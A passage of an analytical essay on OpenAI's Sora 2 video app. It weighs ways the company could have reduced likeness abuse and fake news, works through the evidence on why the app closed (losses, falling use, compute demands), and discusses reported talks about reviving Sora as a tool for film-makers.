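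Restricting access to verified users, much as Fred Heiding of Harvard suggested, would have helped against stalkers and people running many accounts. But OpenAI would have had to collect identity documents from people who mostly wanted to make jokes, and anyone without suitable documents would have been unable to use Sora 2. Verification also deters only people who know they are doing something wrong, and somebody who sends Zelda Williams a video of her father may well think it is a tribute.

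If OpenAI had released the model without a social feed, users would have found it harder to copy an abusive idea with the remix button, and OpenAI could not have recommended racist videos to teenagers, as Ekō found it did. But OpenAI would have given up a large part of its product, which AP saw as a bid for the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to TikTok and Instagram.

Removing the feed might also have backfired, because users would have posted more of their clips on other platforms, where viewers were less likely to know that they were generated. Private sharing would have been a better substitute for the feed. The group-chat memes showed that people wanted a more private product, and Altman admitted that these memes weren't "a great fit" for the app.

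OpenAI could have combined any of these with published criteria for loosening or tightening the rules. Altman's launch post did include one criterion, that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would discontinue the service. This promise was unusually concrete, but it counted only users, so Sora could have passed the test even if it had made life worse for people who appeared in videos without agreeing to it. Six months was also a long time to wait when the first serious problems appeared within hours.

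Better criteria would have measured harm to outsiders and triggered action automatically. For example, OpenAI could have promised to close public cameos whenever independent testers managed to impersonate someone, and to reopen them when the testers failed. It could also have published how many likeness complaints it received and how long it took to answer them. Such criteria can be embarrassing, and a company may be tempted to adjust the measurements. They also work poorly for rare but severe harms, which hardly change an average. Still, they would have given an unknown complainant treatment closer to what Bryan Cranston got.

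If OpenAI had started with opt-in and delayed public cameos, it would have avoided much of the known harm to identifiable people and kept most of what users enjoyed. Since users would have lost so little, OpenAI's decision not to do both is hard to excuse. False news is harder to prevent. Outside testing and a list of current hoaxes would have reduced it, but a realistic video generator can't block all fake news reports without also refusing a lot of fiction.

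### Why did Sora close?

The available evidence points to cost, falling use and a shortage of computing power. Jin and Toonkel report, from a person familiar with the matter, that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. According to the analytics company Similarweb, worldwide users peaked at about a million soon after the launch and then fell below 500,000. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes these as daily users. The loss per user was then:

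- at the peak: $1 million / 1 million = $1 a day, or about $30 a month
- at half the peak: $1 million / 500,000 = $2 a day, or about $60 a month

ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month and included a limited number of Sora videos, and users of the app could make about five videos a day for free.

PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) gives a much higher figure for running costs, $15 million a day, and puts OpenAI's total income from Sora at $1.4 million. The cost estimate looks too high. Sora's product lead mentioned seven million generations a day, which would put the cost at more than $2 per video, but OpenAI charged developers only $1 for ten seconds. The company may have been selling below cost, or the estimate may describe a short peak. The income figure probably leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions, which brought in most of Sora's revenue, but Sora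 lost a lot of money either way.

Interest had been fading for months. New downloads fell by 32 percent from November to December, even though December is normally a good month for apps, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The model had also lost ground to competitors. When OpenAI announced the shutdown, Sora 2 Pro was 19th on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video list, although Arena's voters still ranked it near the top.

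OpenAI might have tolerated the losses if it had not needed the chips. It was weeks away from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and wanted computing power for the coding and business products that would run on it. Anthropic was ahead in that market. The Sora team was about to start training another video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled that model after calculating the cost. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) links the decision to preparations for a possible stock-market listing.

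The closure also ended the Disney deal. Jin and Toonkel report that many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before it was announced, and Axios was told that no money had ever been paid under the deal. The Sora researchers moved to work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

OpenAI doesn't give safety as a reason in any of its published explanations. Altman began his answer to Laurie Segall, in iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), with "It's all about compute." He added that OpenAI had considered putting Sora into ChatGPT, but realised this would have created incentives to make decisions "that we just didn't want to make".

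In *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, Çelebi (2026) used this quotation to claim that OpenAI closed the app to avoid addictive features, but the quotation doesn't support that. Altman was explaining why OpenAI decided against one plan for Sora's future, and he said the discussion came before the shortage of computing power. His remark is some evidence that worries about engagement made Sora harder to rescue, but it doesn't show that they led OpenAI to close it.

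The way OpenAI closed Sora also counts against a safety explanation. It published new safety rules the day before the announcement, which would have been strange if it had already judged the product too dangerous. It kept the app open for another month and the developer interface for six, although its own policy allows faster removal for safety reasons. In the weeks before the closure, it was testing a business version with companies like Disney. The announcement came six days before Altman's six-month deadline, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any finding about whether users' lives were better.

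Safety and copyright problems may still have contributed indirectly. Some employees had thought from the start that a social app built around engagement would hurt OpenAI's brand, and The Decoder writes that this concern grew as low-quality videos accumulated. Blocking popular characters may also have driven users away. But many apps lose half their users once the novelty fades, and no available data separates that effect from the effect of the blocking.

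Gregory was angry about this too. He said things seem to change only for business reasons when there is no real money or will behind safety. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did change several of Sora's rules after complaints about harm, but he seems to be right about the closure.

### The talks about a revival

Sora may return as a tool for film-makers. The Information reported on 13 October 2026 that OpenAI was in talks with Bill Peebles' startup. 智东西 names his co-founders as the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. OpenAI would receive shares in the startup, which could customise Sora extensively. About a month earlier, the founders were planning to train their own video models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. Starting from Sora would presumably save them a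 lot of money.

Neither side had commented publicly when the report came out, and no agreement seems to have been reported since. The most important open question for safety is whether the startup would get the model's weights. If OpenAI kept them and ran the model itself, it could still filter requests and withdraw access. If it handed them over, the startup would have to run its own safeguards, and OpenAI could only rely on the contract. Sharing the weights this way would still be far from an open-weight release, since only one company would receive them and it could keep them private.

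A tool for film-makers would avoid several of the app's problems because it would have identifiable paying customers and probably no public feed. But professionals often need violent or sexual scenes that the app refused to make, so the startup would have a commercial reason to loosen the filters. Studios also want secrecy. The business version that Disney planned to use would have hidden Disney's work from OpenAI. That is reasonable for a company with unreleased films, but a developer that can't see what its customers make has to trust them not to misuse the model.
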